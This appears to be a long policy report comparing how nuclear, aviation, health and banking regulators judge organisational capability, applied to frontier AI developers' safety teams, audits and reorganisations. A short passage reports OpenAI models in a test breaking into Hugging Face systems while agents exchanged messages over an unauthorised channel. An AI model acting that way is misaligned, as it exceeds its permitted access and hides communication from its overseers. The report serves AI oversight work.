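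British Energy was in financial trouble by September 2002. According to the National Audit Office's *Risk management*, its board announced that it could no longer be sure of paying the company's debts, and the government gave it a credit facility of up to £410 million. The commercial pressure behind the cuts was evidently real. Nobody can show that continuing the cuts would have caused an accident, but the audit established that the companies no longer had enough staff for some safety work, which was reason enough to stop.

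The inspectorate's main mistake was probably waiting about a year after accepting the process to check its results. If inspectors had visited soon after the first departures, they could have found the weakened conditions while some of the experts were still there. They had planned a return visit, but the company's next reorganisation disrupted that plan.

### Dounreay's reorganisation since 2023

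ONR has recently examined the same change several times at Dounreay, the Scottish site that failed to keep its own experts in the 1990s. *Dounreay* (2023) summarises an inspection in August 2023, after the site had joined Magnox Ltd, another decommissioning company, and while it was planning a reorganisation called Fit for the Future. Inspectors judged that joining Magnox had not harmed safety. But they warned that Fit for the Future could significantly affect organisational capability, and that planning it was already distracting the site's leaders. They rated the inspection Green.

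The reorganisation began on 1 April 2024. Inspectors returned six weeks later, interviewed people in the new key roles, and read a sample of competence assessments. ONR's *Dounreay* summary for May 2024 records that leaders understood and supported the change, while supervisors and operators were less certain about it. The inspectors gave no rating because it was too early. They recommended quarterly meetings on matters such as vacancies, and a check on the new assurance arrangements in about a year.

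Declining to rate the change was a good decision. After six weeks, there was evidence that the company had written plans and appointed people, but very little about whether the new structure worked, and a Green rating might have suggested that it did.

By autumn 2025 the site was under enhanced regulatory attention, with two enforcement letters and an improvement notice still open. NRS Dounreay's *Performance Report to DSG Site Restoration Sub Group* (2025) describes a recovery plan in which organisational capability was one of five areas of work. This doesn't prove that the reorganisation caused the site's problems, because the improvements ONR (2026) was still reviewing the following summer also concerned equipment in poor condition and compliance with ordinary health and safety rules.

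An inspection in June 2026 was rated Green again, with some minor shortfalls. ONR's *Dounreay* summary also warns that the volume of change, together with future events such as planned retirements, might affect the company's ability to keep the site safe and secure. This was the most important finding, and the rating alone would not have revealed it. ONR asked for further assurance that the company was managing these risks.

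A regulator can sensibly monitor a reorganisation for more than two years at a site where decommissioning takes decades. A frontier developer might reorganise several more times in that period, so a regulator would have to return within weeks and track the combined effect of the changes.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. OpenAI explained that it wanted to integrate the two groups. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (Sina, 2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety team would report to a vice-president of research.

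In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as the team that assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

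There is a reasonable case for the merger, because safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear about a new model earlier and have more influence on its design. But the same executive is now responsible for research progress and for safety objections that would slow it down. The head of both licensing and assurance at Sizewell C had a similar conflict.

To tell which effect is stronger, an assessor would have to look beyond the organisation chart and compare three things before and after the merger: who could delay a release, how much computing power the safety staff controlled, and how often their objections changed a decision.

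Baselines from June and August would make the dispute about the preparedness team much easier to settle, because an assessor could list the team's tasks and see who did each one before and after. The team's name matters very little, since a company can keep the name and move half the people elsewhere, or drop the name while everyone carries on with the same work.

On ONR's scale, a merger that affected a whole department and several layers of management would be in Category 2. A British nuclear licensee would have had to write to ONR 20 working days in advance and explain who would take over the departing head's decisions.

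Heidecke announced his departure from OpenAI days before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed OpenAI's change of corporate form. His departure can't explain how the incident began, because the AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May, and on 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The departure could still have affected the response, so an assessor would want to know who was in charge of safety systems that week.

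No regulator can forbid people to resign, but several departures from the same area can change an organisation as much as a planned cut. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) describes a series of exits as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. ONR's approach would leave a single like-for-like replacement alone but put several changes in one area through the full process.

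### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed one reorganisation at OpenAI before it happened. In October 2025 the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. Fortune (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's said he would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI argued partly that the foundation could become one of the largest nonprofits in the world, according to its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

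The review seems to have changed the result. A comparison by Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. In the final version the nonprofit kept control of safety and security decisions, and the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Both attorneys general attached conditions, and some of California's work like a small management-of-change process:

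| Change at OpenAI | What the California agreement requires |
|---|---|
| A material change to the authority of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| A material amendment to the contract that gives the committee its approval right | A copy, sent promptly |
| A change of control, a new mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights, or a move of headquarters out of California | At least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents |
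| Merging safety teams, cutting safety staff, or moving the head of safety down the hierarchy | No specific notice, though it may come up at regular meetings |

The 21-day rule is well designed. An incomplete notice doesn't count, so OpenAI can't use up the 21 days by sending a vague letter. The attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the agreement doesn't let him refuse consent, whereas ONR can order a licensee to halt. If he objected, he would probably have to go to court, a right both attorneys general reserved, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

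Delaware also requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This wording is broader, but applying it to a merger of two teams would be a stretch. OpenAI therefore probably didn't have to notify either state of its July 2026 reorganisation.

The conditions protect the committee's authority quite well. It can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the restructuring went through, one critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since provided some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that nobody had pushed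 back. Neither the dates nor the reasons are public, so it is hard to tell whether the delays were costly.

The agreement does less to ensure that the committee has the people it needs to use its authority. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. A month before the deadline, OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

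The same group checked 20 commitments and rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", the latter mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. Even determined critics can't check many of these commitments from outside. The group also knew of nothing that had triggered the 21-day notice, so that part of the agreement remained untested.

### Which changes should need notice or consent

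A regulator should require its consent only for changes that affect who can stop dangerous work, and use notice or a register for the rest. If it had to approve every team change at a frontier developer, it would soon be the main obstacle to fixing anything and would spend most of its time on changes that don't matter. The periods and percentages in this table are a starting point, since there is no evidence from AI companies to calculate them from.

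| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sale of the company, a weaker power to stop a release or training run, or a head of safety who moves down a level or starts reporting to the head of research | Consent first |
| Loss of a quarter of safety posts within 12 months, however many steps it takes | Consent before the step that crosses the limit |
| Merging or closing a team that carries out a promise in the safety framework, or cutting it by a tenth | Ten working days' notice, during which the regulator can call the change in |
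| Resignation of a named safety officer or the only expert in a subject | Notice within two working days, naming a stand-in |
| Anything else that affects safety work | An entry in a register |

The limit over 12 months is meant to stop a developer from splitting a large cut into smaller ones that don't need consent. If the team of 20 lost two people at a time, the third cut would bring the total loss to 30% and need consent, whatever the reasons for the first two. Posts that stayed empty for more than three months would count as lost.

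OpenAI's July merger would probably have needed consent under these rules, and the regulator might well have given it. The company would have had to explain in advance how the safety team would object to a decision by its own vice-president.

A developer may also need to move people at once, and should not have to wait ten days after an incident to assign more engineers to the investigation. The regulator could allow emergency moves without notice, provided the developer listed the work those engineers had stopped doing and the move expired after a month. Without an expiry date, the developer might label every change an emergency, much as British Energy's exceptional measures became normal.

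For other changes, the regulator could let the developer reorganise quickly but block its next release until the developer had met the conditions. For example, a company could merge two teams right away but not release a model until the new team had the people and staff training the company had promised. The developer would want to avoid that delay, which would give it a reason to meet the conditions. The rule would also have to cover model training and internal testing, because the Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its models.

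The developer would need to write a baseline and keep a register, and the regulator would need people who could judge a notice within ten days. Without those people, notices would pile up unread even though the company had sent them.

The regulator should visit about a month after a significant change and interview the staff who remain. It should also compare each condition in the original proposal with the final wording that managers signed off. At British Energy, this comparison would have shown that "provide a trained replacement" had been weakened to "provide training".

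## What happens when the company does the assessing for the regulator?

A regulator that wanted to interview safety staff, plant faults and review reorganisations at every frontier developer would need many skilled people, and most people with those skills already work for the developers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had this problem with aircraft manufacturers and handles it through delegation, authorising a company's employees to carry out some of the regulator's checks.

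Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, and aviation authorities in other countries use it too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, shows how much certification work the FAA had delegated by the time of two fatal crashes. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf.

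### How the FAA authorises a company

Since 2009 Boeing has worked under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A company with an ODA sets up a group of employees, the ODA unit, to act for the FAA. The unit's members approve designs, witness tests, inspect parts and issue the airworthiness certificates that confirm each finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA itself approves the design of a new model by issuing a type certificate.

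The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's February 2024 review of Boeing, lists the main qualifications for an ODA. A company needs enough staff and facilities, relevant experience, and an FAA-approved procedures manual that it follows. It must also give members of its ODA unit enough authority to do the work, and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. A company's claim to meet these qualifications is a claim about its capability, which the FAA has to assess before it can rely on the company's other judgements.

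In law, a unit member acting for the FAA is separate from Boeing and must be independent of it. But Boeing still pays her salary and decides whether to promote her.

The ODA also changed who unit members talked to. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the ODA, Boeing appointed and managed them, and its managers and advisers passed information to the FAA. The FAA had far fewer enquiries to handle, but unit members found it harder to raise concerns. The committee's investigators cite a former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems. He told *The Seattle Times* that engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought this check no longer existed.

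An FAA team oversees each company with an ODA. The current rules are in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), an order dated 1 October. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the order prohibits interference with unit members and replaces fixed audits with checks throughout the year. The team reviews eight parts of the company's system, including training, records, internal audits and the correction of faults, and does more checks where the risk is higher.

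For each delegated task, the FAA multiplies the severity of a mistake by its likelihood, which it estimates from the number of corrective actions the company still has to carry out. But a company whose staff are afraid to report faults will have few corrections outstanding, so it may look safer than one whose staff report everything. The FAA separately scores each company's culture, which might reveal the problem if the people scoring it speak to unit members in private.

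### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its stability, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. A reading from a single sensor could activate it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

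The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing (about a third). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (almost nine in ten). The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, but later delegated those too.

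Some unit members knew things that the FAA needed to know. In 2013 one of them agreed to Boeing's plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, which would help it avoid closer scrutiny. In 2016 a unit member asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, both of which were core factors in the two crashes, according to the committee's investigators. The concerns never reached the FAA because no rule required unit members to pass them on.

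In a November 2016 Boeing survey of unit members, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme later told investigators that they had known about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant issue. The survey can't show how many decisions the pressure changed.

FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. They also thought audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features.

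The committee's report came from one party's staff, but the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's watchdog, reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An assessor who checked only whether they followed the procedure would therefore have found little wrong. But the OIG also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's ODA structure did not give unit members enough independence.

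A company can still influence an assessment that the regulator does itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests while it was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

Boeing and the FAA tried to make unit members more independent after the crashes. In 2021 Boeing separated the people who ran its ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members (UM)* (2022) gave instructions for reducing interference and making sure unit members could speak freely to the agency.

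The expert panel that Congress had ordered in 2020 assessed the results of the reorganisation. Between March 2023 and February 2024, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven staff surveys and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them.

Managers could still punish a unit member through her salary or her place on the list for unpaid leave. An engineer's company supervisor influenced her pay and career, and also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Interviews showed that part of the new structure existed only on the organisation chart, although the chart was good evidence of independence on paper.

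Some unit members said that after someone raised a concern about interference, managers treated that person differently or changed their assignments without being asked. The panel did not establish how common this was. Boeing's lawyers had also briefed some of the people the panel interviewed, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the reforms were working, but Boeing provided none. The panel thought the unit had enough people for the time being but was losing experience. Senior engineers had left or retired during the pandemic, and the remaining experts had less time to train newcomers. FAA employees described a similar loss in the teams that oversaw Boeing.

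FAA staff also described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. A unit member who risked her career by taking a strict line could therefore be overruled by the regulator she represented, even if she was protected from Boeing.

According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

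### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA's own inspectors were clearing new aircraft. Taking back the final check did not prevent the failure, because a final inspection can miss a mistake made earlier in production.

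The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the blowout, according to AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The limit was potentially a much stronger penalty than the fines because it restricted how many aircraft Boeing could sell. But investigations and a strike kept production well below the limit in 2024, so it had little direct effect that year.

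The FAA said its inspectors would review production before allowing any increase. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the limit had reached 47 a month by the summer of 2026. Boeing has since built another 737 production line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the company must complete an FAA audit before it can start deliveries from it.

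The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, then gradually returned its right to issue certificates. Boeing had also lost this right for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, while government inspectors certified them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing and the inspectors had produced comparable findings, and it gave Boeing back full responsibility for these certificates from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

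Taking turns was a sensible way to test Boeing before trusting it with every aircraft, but the FAA's announcement included no figures, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own. Comparable findings could also mean that both groups missed the same faults. A better test would have been for both groups to inspect some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's results.

The FAA now seems to be more careful about new designs. When it approved the MAX-7, another version of the aircraft, in August 2026, it said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new or critical areas (FAA, 2026). This is close to how the FAA had intended to divide the work before the MAX crashes.

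### The case for delegation

People who work on an aircraft every day know it better than a visiting inspector, and they can spot a problem while it is still cheap to fix. The MAX case partly supports this argument, because a unit member raised the right concerns about MCAS two years before the first crash. If the rules had required him to tell the FAA, delegation might have helped prevent the accidents.

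The alternative would also be expensive, although the FAA's published material on Boeing doesn't estimate the cost. If the 1,500 unit members spent a third of their time on FAA work, which is an assumption, replacing them would take 500 full-time specialists, about 11 times the number in the office that oversaw Boeing. Even a tenth of their time would mean 150. Many of the specialists would probably come from Boeing, and their knowledge of its aircraft would become outdated after they left.

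The FAA also finds it easier to oversee one company than hundreds of individuals. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes this argument from the FAA's new order. Moving from individuals to companies does reduce the FAA's workload, but it also reduced direct contact between Boeing's unit members and FAA engineers.

Defenders of the system can point out that US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when there were more than ten million commercial flights a year in the country. This shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safe, since pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. The figure also leaves out the MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had approved.

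Delegation works best when the regulator keeps enough experts to examine whatever is new and hears directly from the people it has authorised. The FAA had neither safeguard when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Delegating checks to an AI safety team

An AI regulator could authorise members of a developer's safety team to act on the regulator's behalf. They already have the access and much of the expertise that an outside inspector would lack. But Boeing's unit members decide whether an aircraft meets detailed written rules. AI has few comparable rules, so an employee authorised to decide whether a model was "safe enough" would have to set the standard as well as apply it.

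The regulator could start by delegating narrower questions. An authorised employee could confirm that the developer tested the version it is about to release, ran every test it had promised, and can halt a training run as quickly as it claims. The regulator's own experts would judge new capabilities and new safeguards. Since every frontier model may have some of these, delegation would save an AI regulator less work than it saves the FAA.

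The developer's pace would put the regulator under constant pressure to delegate more. A regulator with three days left to review a model and ten days of work to do would be tempted to hand the rest to the company. The regulator should therefore publish the list of delegated tasks and require its own technical staff to agree in writing before it adds one during a review. This would at least slow the kind of increase that took Boeing's share from a third to almost nine-tenths.

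Authorised employees would also need better protection than Boeing's had. They should have to tell the regulator about any serious safety concern, even if it falls outside the task they were asked to check. Someone outside the release team should decide their pay, and the company should tell the regulator before dismissing or reassigning any of them.

An assessor could check whether the protection works by comparing what happened to people who objected to releases with what happened to people who approved them. If three of the four people who objected lost their safety roles within a year and none of those who approved did, the company would need to explain the difference. Four cases are too few to prove retaliation, but the assessor would know whom to interview.

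The regulator could also run the blind comparison that the FAA did not run. For one release in five, chosen without warning, the regulator's experts and the authorised employees would assess the same model separately.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor checks a company on behalf of its board rather than a regulator. Banks and listed companies have used internal audit for decades, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how frontier developers could use it. The paper found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies covered the whole organisation, as most covered particular models or computer security.

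They suggest auditing three things:

- **Models.** Did the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what the model can really do?
- **Systems.** Would the company's monitoring detect misuse, and could staff contain it?
- **Governance.** Did the right people approve the release, with the right information?

Governance audits are the cheapest, and their results last longest because committees change more slowly than models do. They are also the easiest to pass with documents alone. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed weaknesses that it knew about. A governance audit should therefore follow at least one decision through to the engineers who had to carry it out.

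Timing is a bigger problem at an AI company than at a bank. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases. A developer could release three models between audits. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, or about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, extra reviews after serious incidents, and continuous automated checks for areas that change quickly.

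An internal auditor can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and has time to learn how its teams really work. The main weakness is that the company pays the auditor's salary, as Boeing paid the members of its unit. Reporting to the board protects the auditor from the managers who want to release a model. It gives much less protection if the board wants the release too, or usually defers to a powerful founder.

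Auditors may also have to judge their own past work. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, so a company would probably recruit auditors from its safety team. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before people audit controls they helped design. At a small developer, this could rule out the only person who understands a particular test.

The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories choose who checks how they manage systemic risk, as long as the results go to the board or an equivalent body. A regulator could learn more from these checks by asking for the auditor's reports, including early drafts, and a list of recommendations that managers rejected.

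### Who hires the outside auditor

A company can also bring in outsiders. Gomez and colleagues compare fully in-house, fully outsourced, and co-sourced audit teams. In a co-sourced team, an employee runs the audits and hires specialists to help. The last column of this table adds a stricter arrangement that a regulator could impose.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced | Regulator appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
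| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company | The regulator, from an approved list |
| Who pays | The company, in salaries | The company, in salaries and fees | The company, in fees | The company, through a levy |
| Access | Widest | Full for employees, often limited for outsiders | Broad only if sensitive material leaves the company | Whatever the regulator can legally demand |
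| Who gets the report | The board | The board | The board | The board and the regulator, at the same time |
| What becomes public | What the company agrees to publish | What the company agrees to publish | What the company agrees to publish | A summary by the auditor, without security secrets |
| Who checks competence | The company | The company's chief auditor | The company | The regulator, with a practical test |
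| Failure it addresses | Auditors who don't know how the company works | Employees who lack a specialist skill | Managers who control an auditor's career | Companies that replace a strict auditor with a lenient one |
| Failure it leaves | The company is checking itself | Outsiders may see only what employees show them | The firm may go easy to keep the contract | The regulator's managers may overrule the auditor |

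Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing because it combines inside knowledge with outside expertise and keeps the most secret material within the company. Their preference and ratings are judgements informed by experience in other industries rather than by results from AI developers. Companies can also change arrangements as they grow. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

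Co-sourcing is a good choice for a board that wants to know the truth about its company. It is less useful to a regulator, because the company still chooses the specialists and controls what they see. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions rather than on the underlying evidence.

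Frontier developers' own policies have similar limits. Anthropic arranges both the annual check on whether it follows its own procedures and the external reviews of its Risk Reports. These checks address the risk that a company quietly ignores its policy, but not the risk that it picks a friendly reviewer. Under the White House Accord, companies have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, but each company still chooses its own.

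If the company chooses its auditor, a regulator can still make the choice harder to abuse. It could ban the auditor from selling the company any other services, since an auditor hoping for a consultancy contract has a reason to avoid criticising the company. It could fix the appointment for three years and require a public explanation if the company ended it early. It could also have the auditor send the report to the regulator before the company's managers see it, so that nobody at the company could soften the findings first.

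A regulator that appoints the auditor has more control but also more work. It would need to handle trade secrets, settle disputes about access and avoid sending a developer's rivals to inspect its models. For the first few years, it might do better to choose from two or three qualified auditors that the developer proposes.

### How to check that an auditor is competent

An auditor's independence doesn't help if the auditor can't tell a good test from a bad one. Normally, a separate body would confirm that the auditor is competent, a process called accreditation. But accreditation needs an agreed standard, and there isn't one yet for reviews of frontier developers.

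A regulator could accredit auditors through practical tests. An auditor who wanted to assess models would take the same planted-fault test as a developer's safety team. One who wanted to assess governance would receive an invented developer's records and could talk to people playing its staff. The records might include an approval signed the day after a release, and an organisation chart that shows the head of safety reporting to the board when in practice they report to the head of research. An auditor who read only the documents would catch the late signature but miss the real reporting line, as someone who read only Boeing's documents could have done.

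Very few people might meet the standard for accreditation at first. The regulator could keep the standard but accredit teams instead of individuals, and limit each accreditation to one kind of audit. A firm that understands computer security could then check who has access to a model without claiming to know whether the model is hiding its abilities. Accreditation should expire after about a year, because the methods change quickly.

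The regulator should also review each auditor's past work. After a serious incident, it could check the last audit to see whether the auditor examined the part of the company that failed and, if so, whether the auditor missed the problem or reported it and managers ignored the report. The answers would help the regulator decide whether to replace the auditor, widen the audit or act against the company.

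The same review should cover the regulator's own decisions. If its managers overruled an auditor, the file should contain the auditor's objection, the reason for rejecting it and the name of the person who decided. Publishing the number of these cases each year would make it harder for a developer to keep taking its case to more senior officials until one agreed.

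## Why have regulators approved organisations that were not capable?

A regulator can study an organisation for months and still misjudge it. British inspectors accepted British Energy's process for cutting staff, then found about a year later that the cuts had gone too far. The FAA let Boeing approve most of its own work on the 737 MAX. Two other misjudgements, of an English hospital and a Scottish bank, are easier to analyse because official investigators later read the assessors' files and questioned the people involved.

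Each cause of a mistaken approval needs a different remedy. Hiring more staff won't help a regulator that asks the wrong question. A regulator that trusts documents too much needs to see the work being done, and one that relies on another body needs to find out what that body knows. If a regulator is reluctant to act, more evidence may not help, because it may already have all it needs.

### Mid Staffordshire

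In 2007 the organisation that ran Stafford's main hospital applied to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence within the National Health Service (NHS). Monitor, the regulator that decided such applications, judged whether applicants were well governed and financially sound. It approved this one on 30 January 2008, with effect from 1 February.

Care at the hospital was appalling between 2005 and 2008, according to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis. Two days before Monitor's decision, the Healthcare Commission, a separate body that checked the quality of care, wrote to the hospital to say it was launching an investigation, but nobody told Monitor.

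Parts of Monitor's assessment were careful. In October and November 2007, two assessors met the hospital's directors, clinical managers and auditors, as well as local health officials. Independent accountants reviewed its working capital and financial reporting. On 5 December, Monitor's directors questioned the hospital's whole board. The minutes record 46 questions, of which 23 were about finance, 15 about governance and eight about the quality of care.

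The follow-up questions were just as lopsided. One of Monitor's executives asked about unproductive surgeons and overspending on temporary staff, then pressed the point three more times. Another director asked how the hospital protected quality while it cut costs. The director of nursing replied that "quality is what drives our business", which Francis thought was little more than advertising, but Monitor moved on to other questions.

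The hospital's own business plan gave Monitor good reasons to press harder. It showed that the equivalent of 103 full-time nursing, midwifery and health visiting posts had been cut in two years. It also reported that the hospital was among the worst in the country for having enough nurses on duty, and that fewer than half the staff would want to be treated there. The director of nursing was still reviewing how many nurses the wards needed. She later told the inquiry that if Monitor had asked what proper staffing would cost, she would have had to say she didn't know.

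Monitor noticed the hospital's high death rate but accepted a poor explanation for it. On an index where 100 means as many deaths as expected for the patients treated, the hospital had scored 127 in 2005/06. Managers blamed errors in recording patients' illnesses and said the score had since fallen to about 101. That figure covered only May to August 2007, too short a period to compare reliably with a full year. The managers also pointed out that 1.94% of all their patients had died, slightly below the national 2.02%. But among patients with the conditions the index covers, 6.31% had died, compared with 4.78% nationally. Monitor's lead assessor was an accountant, and nobody on his team had long experience of managing clinical care.

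### What Monitor took on trust

Monitor assumed that ministers would not have supported the application if the Department of Health or the regional health authority had concerns. The regional authority also told the assessors directly that it had no concerns about quality. The second volume of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) explains that this was weak evidence because the authority had about one and a half staff for each NHS organisation it oversaw and relied too heavily on assurances from the hospital's board. The authority was therefore repeating the board's opinion of itself to Monitor, having done little to check it.

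The Healthcare Commission knew more than Monitor did. It had been sending the hospital alerts about unusually high death rates, and one of its managers emailed Monitor's lead assessor on 8 November to invite him to call. Neither later remembered a conversation, and Francis concluded that the assessor had failed to follow up. In 2005, Monitor's chairman had written that both regulators would "look pretty silly" if Monitor approved a hospital that the commission had doubts about. The next year the two regulators signed an agreement to share information, but Monitor never required its assessors to check with the commission.

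The hospital also didn't volunteer information that Monitor hadn't asked for. This included a report it received from the Royal College of Surgeons in October 2007, which described its surgical division as dysfunctional. Francis did not think the chief executive and chair had deliberately concealed the report, but he criticised their habit of leaving Monitor to find problems for itself.

KPMG's *Learning and Implications from Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), which Monitor commissioned, found that independent accountants checked applicants' finances but nobody did the same for quality. KPMG was not entirely detached, since it had been the hospital's external auditor, and Monitor's note of a meeting with the firm in October 2007 records the view that the hospital was ready. Even so, the review's criticisms of Monitor closely match the inquiry's.

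The Healthcare Commission used a very different method when it investigated the hospital between March and October 2008. Its staff worked with outside experts, followed the path of emergency patients through the hospital, and interviewed over 300 people. A regulator could not do this for every applicant, but it could follow one kind of patient through one department.

Francis concluded that the approval was wrong "even without the benefit of hindsight", and that Monitor should at least have postponed it. Monitor already knew that the hospital was missing targets for infections and emergency waiting times, but it approved the application and sent a private letter asking for improvement. Its chairman argued that most applicants had problems of some kind, and that testing every part of a hospital would be hugely expensive. That justifies not investigating everything, but it does not justify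 Monitor's failure to make a phone call.

### Royal Bank of Scotland

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks, supervised Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) continuously. The FSA's closest equivalent to an approval was its decision in 2006 and 2007 that RBS was run well enough to deserve lighter supervision, which it called a "regulatory dividend". RBS failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse.

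Most of what outsiders know about this supervision comes from the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The FSA was describing its own mistakes, so it had reasons to be gentle with itself. Parliament's Treasury Committee had two specialist advisers, Bill Knight and Sir David Walker, who gave evidence on the report, according to the Treasury Committee's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011). The FSA's account is nevertheless damning about how few people it had assigned to the bank:

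| Date | Supervisors for RBS |
|---|---:|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 count half of a team that supervised both RBS and Barclays. At the end of 2007, RBS had 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries. One supervisor covered the investment banking arms of both banks. When that person left in September 2007, a colleague did the work alongside an existing job for about seven months.

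These supervisors still held 511 meetings with RBS between the start of 2005 and its failure, slightly more than the average for its large competitors. But because of the FSA's priorities, they spent many of their hours on questions such as whether banks treated customers fairly and whether banks' models met new international capital rules. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed concerned whether banks were financially sound.

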